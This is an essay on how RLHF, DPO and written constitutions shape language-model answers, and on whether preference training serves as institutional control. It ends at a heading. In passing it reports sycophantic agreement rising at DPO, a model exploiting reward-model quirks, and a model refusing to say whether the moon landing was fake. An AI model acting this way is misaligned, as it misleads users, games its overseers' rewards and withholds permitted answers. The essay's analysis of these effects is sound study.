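# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Alignment Tool or Instrument of Institutional Control

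## How preference training changes what a language model says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for shaping the behaviour of a language model that has already learned to predict text. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. RLHF is one form of preference training, which is any training on judgements, made by people or an AI, about which of two answers is better. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls RLHF the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals. The model's developer decides what those goals mean in practice, which is why RLHF has become a subject of political as well as technical dispute.

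In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked two versions of the same OpenAI model, "How can I steal from a grocery store without getting caught?" GPT-3, the base model trained only to predict text, replied with more questions of the same sort, including one about getting away with murder, much as a web page listing such questions might continue. InstructGPT, the version trained with RLHF, answered with a paragraph of practical advice on shoplifting.

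Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators, the people paid to compare answers, to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The model learned the same priority, so it did not give the refusal that a reader used to current chatbots would expect. The researchers added that the same techniques could make a model refuse, and developers now use them for that too.

On one reading, the difference between the two versions is a gain in safety and usefulness, since training turns an erratic text predictor into an assistant that does what people ask and can learn to withhold answers that would injure someone. On another, it is a form of control, since whoever writes the instructions decides what the model will tell its users, on shoplifting or any other subject. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked models to judge invented incidents between countries.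 The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed no clear bias for or against China. The chat version, after post-training (all the training that follows the base model), strongly favoured China.

Christiano and colleagues developed reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, where people could recognise good behaviour more easily than they could write a formula for it. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes how the method came to be used in chatbots. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019, with people picking the best of four completions, and Stiennon and colleagues used pairwise choices to train models that summarise text in 2020. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to general instructions with InstructGPT, and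 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used it to train a general chat assistant to be helpful and harmless. InstructGPT is long obsolete as a product, but it remains a useful example because OpenAI published its annotators' instructions, which developers normally keep private.

### From instructions to a trained model

OpenAI's annotators first wrote example answers to some of about 13,000 training prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The resulting model at least tried to answer questions, and all later training depended on comparisons.

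The annotators compared answers under written instructions. The version OpenAI published, which was for the final evaluations, requires answers to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and defines each term at length. Harmless answers, for example, contain no abusive language, unrequested sexual or violent content, bad real-world advice or promotion of illegal activity. These aims can conflict, so the instructions have to rank them. OpenAI put helpfulness first when annotators produced training data, which explains the shoplifting answer, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model.

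Small instructions to annotators can also noticeably change a model's answers. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and then listed the relevant factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came partly from their instruction to annotators to reward epistemic humility. The annotators may have favoured answers that hedged, which would have trained the model to hedge.

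An annotator ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, which yields between six and 36 pairs per prompt. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that ranking is more practical than writing because it is far easier for both people and models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. But an answer can rank first even when all the answers shown are wrong. Training can also discard how strongly annotators preferred an answer. Bai and colleagues had them record this on an eight-point scale, then reduced each judgement to a winner and a loser for training.

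The pairs go to the reward model, a language model altered so that its output is a single number, the score of an answer to a given prompt. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would not change any prediction. In a test of how well they generalised, OpenAI's reward models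 predicted the choices of the annotators they had learned from about 72% of the time, and those of other annotators about 70% of the time.

Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things compressed into that single number, along with the annotator's culture and the design of the screen they worked at. The score doesn't show whether an answer lost points for being false, rude or unwelcome. This matters for the dispute between safety and control because the two sides want to tell those reasons apart.

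In the last step the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this process goes wrong, so developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons: the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model may lose its variety and collapse into a few high-scoring answers. The model that strikes the best possible balance between score and penalty has an exact form:

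$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is a possible answer. The starting model gives that answer with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the ideally trained model gives it with probability $\pi^*(y \mid x)$, and $r(x,y)$ is the answer's score. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to one. Training multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score.

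The trained model's behaviour depends heavily on $\beta$. As a toy example, suppose that a starting model answers a request with either a full reply (90% of the time) or a refusal (10%), and that the refusal scores one point higher, which corresponds to annotators preferring it 73% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, the ideally trained model refuses 23% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.2, it refuses 94% of the time, so a weak penalty can turn a moderate majority among annotators into nearly uniform behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.02, though a real training run stops well before it reaches the formula's optimum.

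Because the formula multiplies probabilities that already exist, preference training is better described as changing the likelihood of responses a model can already give than as adding new ones. For example, *MLLMEraser* (2025) shows Qwen2-VL-7B, a model for text and images, refusing a sensitive request before any safety training, and treats later training as strengthening an existing tendency. Some of a trained model's refusals may therefore not come from preference training.

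The reweighting nonetheless has a large effect for the little computation it takes. OpenAI's annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred even the answers of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took under 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Developers can therefore change a model's behavior without training a new one from scratch, whether their aims are good or bad.

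### Variants, and what developers use now

RLHF in this form is laborious. It requires a separate reward model, and the language model has to keep generating answers throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with both. Their argument starts from the formula for the ideally trained model and solves it for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

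An answer's score is thus $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised its probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the term involving $Z(x)$, which is hard to compute, cancels. The formula then gives a prediction of annotators' choices from the language model's own probabilities. This lets the developer train directly on the recorded pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer and lowering that of each rejected one. The corrections are largest where the model ranks a pair in the wrong order.

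DPO pursues the same objective as RLHF without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning step. Because DPO still relies on annotators' judgements, Coyne applies almost all of his analysis of annotators to it as well.

With AI feedback, a language model prompted with some criteria replaces the human annotator in choosing between answers. The best-known form also uses written principles, in which the developer states how its model should behave. *Claude's Constitution*, an early account of Anthropic's method, describes two phases. The model first learns to criticise and revise its own answers using the principles. Then, during reinforcement learning, an AI uses the same principles to choose the more harmless of two answers. Anthropic reported that the resulting model had received no human data on harmlessness. Human judgement still shaped the model through the drafting of the principles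 and whatever the judging model had already absorbed from people, rather than through thousands of comparisons.

Post-training, in the broad sense, can also teach a model principles without using preferences between answers. In 2026, Anthropic's Alignment Science blog described experiments in which researchers trained a base model on documents written by other models, including fictional stories and texts about who Claude is, before training it on sample conversations.

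As of 2025 and 2026, developers mix these methods. The clearest examples are the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish their training recipes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training that starts with imitation of example answers, continues with DPO, and ends with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result and supply the reward. In 125,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answer. The developers assumed that the larger model would write better, so nobody compared the answers. A GPT model judged other pairs.

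The commercial developers disclose less. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the safety document released with the model, that post-training aims for behaviour in line with the values in Claude's constitution. It also lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid crowd workers, so written principles have supplemented human comparisons there without fully replacing human workers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason before it answers, which allows it to follow the "specific guidelines and model policies" that OpenAI has set. According to Lambert's book, outsiders do not know how much of the feedback behind the companies' latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

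Because the OLMo family's intermediate versions are published, researchers can also test what each training stage does. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked how strongly the models favoured harmless options. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, this preference was flat from the base model through the imitation stage and jumped at DPO. In OLMo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model that went through the same sequence of stages, it stayed near the base model's value throughout. The difference probably comes from the preference pairs, which ranked ways of behaving in conversation for the Instruct model and the quality of reasoning for the Think model. If so, the values come from what the pairs reward rather than from the optimisation method.

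But preference pairs can also reward behavior that nobody chose. In OLMo 3 7B, the rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with what the user has said, more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed high afterwards. Pairs made by contrasting a large and a small model produced more of it than pairs judged by a GPT model. This result is hard to reconcile with a theory that every change in a trained model's answers expresses its developer's will.

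### The other layers that shape an answer

Preference training sits between other controls, and a user who meets a refusal usually cannot tell which of them produced it.

A developer first shapes what a model says by choosing its training text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, reports more than ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It also reports that OpenAI removed illegal material with keyword rules and classifiers (models that sort text into categories). A model may never learn what a filter removes, and later reweighting will not bring it back. The summary also lists synthetic data from OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6. Those models had already been through post-training, so their habits may pass to the new model through this data.

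System prompts are instructions that the developer or a business building on the model places ahead of the user's message after training is complete. They change the model's behaviour without changing the model itself, but they work as well as they do because of training. In OpenAI's tests of whether a user can override such higher-priority instructions, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of the time.

Output filters act on a conversation from outside the model. Anthropic uses what it calls real-time classifier guards on Claude Opus 5 to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as the same underlying model, but when it released them in 2026, it offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and Fable 5 to the public with additional safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. If one of those safeguards blocks an answer in Fable 5 that Mythos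 5 would give, preference training cannot explain the difference, because both have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Researchers who want to study the trained model by itself therefore have to remove the outer layers. OpenAI runs its main safety evaluations without system-level safeguards for this reason. Anthropic goes further and keeps a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5, with the harmlessness safeguards removed, to measure how much the model could help someone trying to build a biological weapon.

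Training also works together with systems outside the model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when the surrounding system flags a user as potentially high-risk, and to apply stricter limits on matters such as sexual content and eating disorders when the system predicts that a user is under 18. In both cases the surrounding system classifies the user and training changes how the model answers, so RLHF alone is not responsible for the result.

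### Where someone must choose a value

People decide which answer should win, because the two formulas don't specify it. They make these decisions at particular points, and Coyne groups the ones about annotation into selection, instructions, validation and aggregation.

Developers choose both the prompts and the people who judge the responses, and both choices affect what the model says. Only 1.1% of the prompts that trained InstructGPT's reward model asked for a moral judgement, and 7.7% asked for opinionated content. The model therefore had to extrapolate from rather few examples on contested questions, and a developer who includes more of them, or different ones, will get a different model. To choose annotators, the OpenAI researchers first labelled a set of texts as sensitive or not, then favoured candidates who agreed with their labels, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. This is a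 reasonable way to find careful workers, but it also makes the researchers' own sense of what is sensitive a condition of employment, which bears on whose views the feedback represents.

The wording of instructions can change annotators' judgments even when the topic stays the same. Coyne contrasts asking annotators which answer best fits company policy with asking whether most people would find an answer offensive. The same annotator could honestly favor an answer under one instruction and reject it under the other.

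To validate annotations, a developer must decide what counts as a mistake. It may compare them with "gold" labels written by its own staff, which treats any annotator who disagrees with the staff as wrong. Or it may measure how far annotators agree with one another, which treats departures from the group as errors. The developer must also decide how to combine judgments when several people label the same answer. If six out of ten call it harmful, the developer can record "harmful" and discard the minority view, or record 60% and train the reward model on the disagreement. This choice seldom arose for InstructGPT, because OpenAI saved money by having a single annotator label most comparisons.

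Coyne's four headings do not cover every choice. Someone also sets $\beta$, which determines how far the scores can override the starting model's tendencies. Someone drafts the written principles, decides which models they cover, and decides how readily an output filter should fire. Anthropic's current constitution, *Claude's constitution*, applies to the company's general-access models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

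Outsiders can see some of these choices in published documents, but they can rarely trace their effects. Lambert's lecture makes this point about OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI publishes the document but not the comparisons and training meant to put it into practice, so nobody outside the company can check whether the finished model reflects the instructions its annotators received.

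## Whose judgement the feedback carries

The phrase "human feedback" makes it easy to infer that a model trained on people's judgements is aligned with human values. That inference holds only if three things are true.

1. The annotators' choices express their own judgement of the answers.
2. Their judgement is a reliable guide to human values, or they have some right to speak for everyone else.
3. Training carries their judgement into the model without changing it much.

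The claim about training holds up fairly well, at least for moderate amounts of it. OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted an annotator's choice almost as often, roughly as well as another annotator would have. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how much training it takes for this to break down. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained a language model to score well on one and used the other as a check. The two reward models' scores stayed close for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the language model had begun to exploit its quirks.

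The claims about the annotators are weaker. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT was aligned to several groups, including the annotators, the researchers who instructed them, and the customers whose prompts supplied the training data. Most of those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues said that they were not presenting any of these groups as the right source of preferences, and that no one can train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once. In the paper that made RLHF famous, they therefore claimed only to have fitted a model to a particular set of people for a particular purpose.

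### Three jobs an annotator might have

An annotator may mark an answer as harmful when the model's designers think it is harmless. Coyne argues that what the designers should do then depends on the annotator's role, and that the research literature rarely makes that role clear.

If the annotator's job is extension, the annotator judges as the designers would in the many cases they have no time to look at. When the annotator disagrees with the designers, the annotator has made a mistake, and they can overrule it without reconsidering their own view. If the job is to supply evidence, the annotator may have noticed something the designers missed, and they would be irrational to ignore it. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a medical claim is true, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. If the annotator holds authority, the designers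 have a reason to comply even when they remain convinced the annotator is wrong, as a citizen has a reason to accept a vote that went the other way.

Nobody acquires this authority just by being hired to compare answers. Coyne thinks a group of annotators could acquire it if the developer drew them at random from the population, or made them representative of it, and agreed to be bound by their decisions. Coyne argues that annotators could have authority over the designers they work for, because governments sometimes set up agencies with the power to supervise the governments that created them. This comparison shows that such an arrangement is possible, but not that any AI developer has made one.

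The annotator's job affects every step of the work:

| Annotator's job | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the work | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who tend to judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own labels, or with other annotators | A single verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
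| Give evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare annotators with one another | Usually a single verdict |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Avoid both comparisons, since honest members of a community differ | The share of annotators who said yes |
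| Exercise authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to produce this? | Avoid both comparisons | A fair procedure, with majority vote as the usual starting point |

Some of these jobs can't be combined. A company that removes annotators for disagreeing with it can't also claim that those who remain speak for the public. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers themselves aim to follow the facts or the community's standards. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. In an example Coyne borrows from the political philosopher David Estlund, we have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get things right and because the jurors were chosen at random.

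Coyne recommends different roles for feedback depending on the question. Designers should decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, while the right dose of a medicine should depend on factual evidence. Whether to repeat offensive words from popular songs should depend on the community's standards. Coyne would have the public decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Although the election had a winner, a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

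That last assignment is debatable. OpenAI's published instructions treated a similar case as a question of accuracy. Under those instructions, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise, and an annotator should mark down an answer that calls the matter unclear. Coyne's scheme works only after someone has decided which questions are political and which are factual, and whoever decides that already holds much of the power the scheme is meant to allocate.

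### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked of their annotators

InstructGPT is the clearest case of annotators extending the researchers' own judgement. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to those of OpenAI. Their hiring fits this description. The soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers applied to both candidates' rankings of answers and their flagging of sensitive text. The researchers also graded candidates' own replies to delicate prompts, looking for about six out of seven. Once hired, annotators could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room.

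Nineteen of the roughly 40 annotators answered an anonymous survey. Of those who answered, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or over, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. They were far from a representative sample of humanity, but they didn't need to be one, because they were hired to apply someone else's standard. The survey is a reason to criticize the researchers only if someone claims that the annotators represented the public, and the paper says they did not.

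Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of annotators from the same suppliers, without screening them, and used none of their work in training. This group also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, and its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened annotators did. This is decent evidence that the model did not appeal only to the people the researchers had chosen. It is weaker evidence about contested subjects, because most of the prompts asked for ordinary writing and answers, and two people can agree that InstructGPT is better than GPT-3 while disagreeing about what counts as offensive.

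The instructions were less clear than the hiring. Annotators had to favour helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and in borderline cases to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That choice leaves room for personal taste, while the screening and the chat room pushed annotators towards the researchers' views. Coyne calls the likely result fragmentation, where some annotators guess what the company wants, others report what they think, and the reward model learns from the mixture. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. It is a reasonable guess, though nobody seems to have tested it by giving similar annotators the same answers under clearer instructions.

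During the project, OpenAI stopped asking annotators whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because the question required too much speculation about how people would use the text. It asked instead about particular features, such as whether an answer denigrated a protected group or contained violent content. These narrower questions are easier to answer consistently, but they leave annotators less room to decide what counts as harm.

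Anthropic took the opposite approach in the same year. Bai and colleagues said they did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless", and they mostly let their crowdworkers interpret the words for themselves. They chose workers by spot-checking how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations with the model were, on the assumption that such people would also have better judgement. They did not exclude workers for disagreeing with the researchers. Coyne interprets this as evidence-gathering, and the researchers' stated hope for the "wisdom of the crowd" supports that interpretation.

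When the researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers', the two agreed only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor; chance would give 50%. It would be poor for a project like InstructGPT, where the annotators' job was to apply the researchers' judgement. If crowdworkers are instead there to supply independent evidence, they are worth consulting because they sometimes disagree with the researchers, but the figure alone can't show whether they had better judgement or were just less careful.

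There are reasons to doubt these workers' judgement. When the researchers first identified their most prolific workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, so a few people's tastes had a large influence. The workers were also weak on facts, often preferring answers with web links that didn't work, though one click would have exposed the problem. Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much fact-checking.

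The crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks, but the researchers decided how to mix the results. The two goals conflict so sharply that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other. The main dataset contained about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions, which makes the researchers' choice less important, though it still matters. Coyne suggests that the researchers may also have influenced the workers' judgement through a Slack channel that Anthropic ran for them. Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to keep pay fair and hear about problems, so it looks less like interference than OpenAI's chat room does.

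Commercial practice since then seems closer to OpenAI's model. Lambert describes how developers buy comparisons from specialised companies. The two sides agree on detailed instructions that cover corner cases and priorities, and the supplier delivers the data in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of about $500,000. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones because of poor quality. If the buyer decides what counts as poor quality, the annotators are mostly applying the buyer's judgement.

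### Credit and blame

Coyne uses the term "misattribution" for a mismatch between how a developer describes its feedback and how it gathered it. For example, a company might announce that an independent panel of citizens decided how its chatbot should discuss immigration, when in fact the company trained the panel on its own example answers, dropped the members who kept disagreeing, and averaged away the remaining dissent. The panel would then have done little more than extend the company's judgement, but the company would be crediting it with authority.

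This matters because evidence and authority can each shift some of the responsibility away from a developer if its chatbot's answer injures someone. A developer that honestly deferred to doctors on a medical question can say it had good reason to trust them, and one that honestly deferred to a representative panel can say it had no right to overrule the panel. The company in the example would have the same excuse without having given up any control. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term from the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham, and suggests that "responsibility laundering" may be a better name here.

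Neither of the 2022 papers seriously overstates whose judgement its feedback represents. OpenAI's researchers said whose preferences they were using, and Anthropic's said how little they had checked. Overstatement is more likely when others summarise the results. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the literature often refers to "human preferences" or "human values", whereas their own feedback came from 40 contractors who were paid and given instructions.

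Critics are mistaken if they treat every habit of a trained model as company policy. No one at Anthropic wanted answers with dead links, but the crowdworkers rewarded them. Such a result isn't evidence of what the company wanted the model to say, though the company is still responsible for it because it chose the method and sold the product.

### When written principles replace the comparisons

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training with written principles, an AI applies the principles and no annotator compares answers for harmlessness. Coyne argues that this increases the designers' influence even as the human workforce shrinks, because a principle specific enough to guide an AI reveals far more about its author's preferences than an instruction to avoid harm does. Earlier work by Kundu and colleagues, as *C3AI* (2025) summarises it, is consistent with this argument. A few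 general principles about the good of humanity were enough to produce a fairly harmless assistant, but specific principles gave finer control over its behaviour.

The AI that applies the principles also shapes the feedback, because it has to decide what "respectful" or "harmful" means in each case. It draws on the large body of human writing from which it learned language. Coyne treats this as a kind of evidence about how people use such words, though nobody can say whose usage prevailed.

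Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares a model in this position to a judge. When several readings fit the applicable rule and earlier cases equally well, a judge must choose between them on other grounds, such as fairness or policy. No one can draft principles completely enough to prevent this. OpenAI encountered the problem when it had a model rank answers according to its Model Spec. One line of the document says that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, and OpenAI acknowledged that different interpretations of such a line would lead to different rankings. The developer therefore exercises judgement twice, first in writing the principles and then in choosing the model that interprets them.

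A published document makes the judgement behind the feedback more visible, because anyone can read it and object to a sentence in it, whereas thousands of crowdworkers' choices are practically unreadable. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the Model Spec as both a framework for the company's own training and evaluation and a public reference point for criticism. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the first draft drew on the company's existing documentation, its research and its experience in designing model behaviour. The document therefore still extends the company's judgement, but does so openly under the company's name.

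The word "constitution" could mislead people, since it suggests that someone ratified the text. Anthropic took some of its early principles from a respected source, the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but that doesn't give them a mandate, because Anthropic chose which parts to use and what to add. A reader also can't assume that the model follows the document. As of February 2025, according to *C3AI*, researchers had not yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution.

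### Letting the public write the principles

One natural remedy for doubts about a constitution's authority is to have the public write it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to do this with 1,002 American adults, run by a team from Anthropic and the San Francisco-based Collective Intelligence Project. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools did not let the researchers balance it by race. They also excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI, after a pilot without that filter produced poor data.

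The participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on each other's. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and proposals they thought irrelevant, which left 275. They rejected the idea that an AI should report illegal activity, for example, on the grounds that the model could not do so. They also supplied 21 initial statements of their own, including an instruction for the AI to protect free speech and not engage in censorship, even of harmful or offensive content.

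To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. This prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. The cut-off was 0.723, roughly the score of a statement that 85% of each group supports. The researchers chose it so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, and had no independent reason for that level.

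More than half of the statements fell below the cutoff. A rule like this suits a document that people must share, but it favours principles that hardly anyone opposes, such as being respectful or easy to understand. It mostly produces no principles on the questions that divide the public, where the public's authority is most needed.

The researchers then trained two models with different constitutions but everything else the same, including the crowdworkers' feedback on helpfulness. Any systematic difference between the models must therefore come from the constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour to aim for than bad behaviour to avoid.

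The two models scored almost identically on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters judged them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The models also differed on some sensitive questions. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model gave a long explanation of why scientists accept that it was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

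On political opinion surveys, though, the public's model matched Americans slightly less well than the other model did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with the public's demand for impartiality. People can want a chatbot that doesn't voice their opinions, so a model may follow the public's instructions closely and still resemble the public less. A test of resemblance would wrongly count this against it.

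The participants had more authority than InstructGPT's annotators, since their votes determined most of the text. But the researchers moderated the statements, merged similar ones, reworded them for training and set the cut-off. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Huang and colleagues are open about this. They do not claim that the result expresses the will of the American public, and they note that the process gave people no say in how the company is run.

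OpenAI has been more ambitious. OODA Loop reported that when the company formed a team for what it calls collective alignment, it spoke of "encoding" public input into its products so that future models would align to the values of humanity. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) opens by stating that no one person or organisation should decide ideal AI behaviour for everyone. It then reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

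The participants did not read the Model Spec. Each of them ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, rank the same answers according to the Spec. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the document.

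The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To turn them into proposed changes, OpenAI had researchers and reasoning models look for patterns in the responses. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. Internal reviewers weighed the proposals against the company's safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks such as mass manipulation. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. It said it was less likely to adopt proposals that affected the higher-ranking rules in the Spec.

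Under Coyne's scheme, the survey is evidence about what people want, and nobody outside OpenAI exercised authority. Participants also had the least influence where they differed most from the company. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update*, OpenAI clarified its wording on political content but refused to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and it put off a change on erotica. Less than two months later, the company announced that it would allow erotica for adults. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive defended the decision against a wave of criticism. The survey may have influenced that decision, but the company chose the timing and the terms.

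Calling the study misattribution would be unfair, because OpenAI described the internal review and listed doubts about legitimacy among the study's limitations. When it released CoVal, a dataset of scoring criteria that members of the public had written, OpenAI said the criteria represented the participants' perspectives and not its own. An account of the study would be misleading if it kept the opening statement and the 80% but left out who made the decision.

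Choosing the panel is also a form of power. Coyne gives the example of jury learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues that models each annotator separately and lets the person running the system decide which groups determine the outcome, and in what proportions. That person can give a minority influence it would lose in a simple average, but could also fill the jury with people who are sure to agree.

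### The case for leaving it to the designers

Given how hard it is to hand authority to the public, perhaps developers should make the decisions themselves and say so. One argument for this is consistency, since principles conflict and a model has to act anyway. Huang and colleagues left these conflicts to their model and admitted that much more human input would be needed in practice. A single team can settle each conflict once, write down the answer, and treat departures as mistakes. Annotators deciding for themselves won't produce a single standard, as the agreement rates at both companies show. But where reasonable people disagree, a consistent rule always favours the same side, so this argument works better for everyday conflicts than for political ones.

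Designers also know things that participants don't. People in OpenAI's study judged one conversation at a time, and a persuasive political message that seems harmless in a single conversation may look different when someone can generate a million of them, each written for a different voter. That is a good reason to let the company weigh risks that appear only at scale, but little reason to defer to it on other questions. Coyne points out that designers have no special insight into whether a medication dose is right, and building language models doesn't make a person an authority on what a community finds offensive.

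Coyne also accepts that companies have a reputational claim, and perhaps a free-speech claim, over how their models talk, because the models talk to customers in the companies' name. The claim is strongest for matters of style and weakens as a decision affects more people who never agreed to it. For that reason, Coyne also warns that leaving everything to designers risks elitism and paternalism.

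The best argument for developers making these decisions themselves is probably accountability. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, its developer can't then blame a panel, a crowd or a constitution that somebody else wrote. Coyne takes seriously the worry that spreading decisions around could leave nobody responsible for the harm. But outsiders can hold a company to its decisions only if they know what they were. The published InstructGPT instructions let other people argue with OpenAI's priorities, but such openness has not become normal. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, not even the developers of open models had released a full set of human preference data together with the methods they used to collect it.

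## What would make preference training an instrument of institutional control

An organisation has institutional control over a model's users if it can decide which facts and values they get from the model, and they can neither see nor contest the decision. This differs from power over the model itself, which a developer has when it chooses whose judgements to use as feedback. Institutional control comes in degrees, since a decision may be partly visible and users who dislike it may have alternatives.

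Some critics claim that preference training could serve institutional control, others that companies and governments already use it that way, and others that it is inherently a form of control, whatever values it teaches. Evidence for one of these claims may do little to support the others. A method can be well suited to censorship before any censor has used it, and a proven case of abuse shows nothing about a developer who trains a model not to explain how to build a bomb. Anyone who says the abuse is already happening also has to show that preference training caused the model's behavior, because a developer has several other ways to change what a model says.

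### A tool that works for any purpose

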